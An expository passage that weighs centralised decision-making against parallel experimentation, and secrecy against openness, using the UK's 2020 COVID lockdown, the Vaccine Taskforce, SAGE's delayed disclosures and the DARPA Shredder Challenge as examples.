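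Central command makes decisions faster but spreads any mistake everywhere at once. In March 2020 all four nations of the United Kingdom followed much the same policy, so a wrong judgement affected everyone, and no region served as a comparison. A central authority can still guard against its own errors by trying several options at once. The Commons committees that criticised the lockdown decisions praised the Vaccine Taskforce, a small team with its own leader and direct access to the prime minister, which quickly ordered several types of vaccine before anyone knew which would work. It could do this because a failed vaccine wasted only money, but the same approach would not work for a lockdown, which a country cannot both impose and not impose at the same time.

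Secrecy protected the closed teams in the Shredder Challenge, and MIT's staff could spot fake photographs partly because DARPA had kept the banner secret. But secrecy also keeps out people who might notice a mistake. The government did not publish a list of SAGE's members or the minutes of its March meetings until May 2020, so outside scientists could not examine the reasoning when it mattered most. A reasonable compromise is to publish the assumptions behind a policy but keep secret the details that an opponent could exploit, such as how staff detect false reports. In an epidemic, there is no rival team that could use the published assumptions to change its plans.
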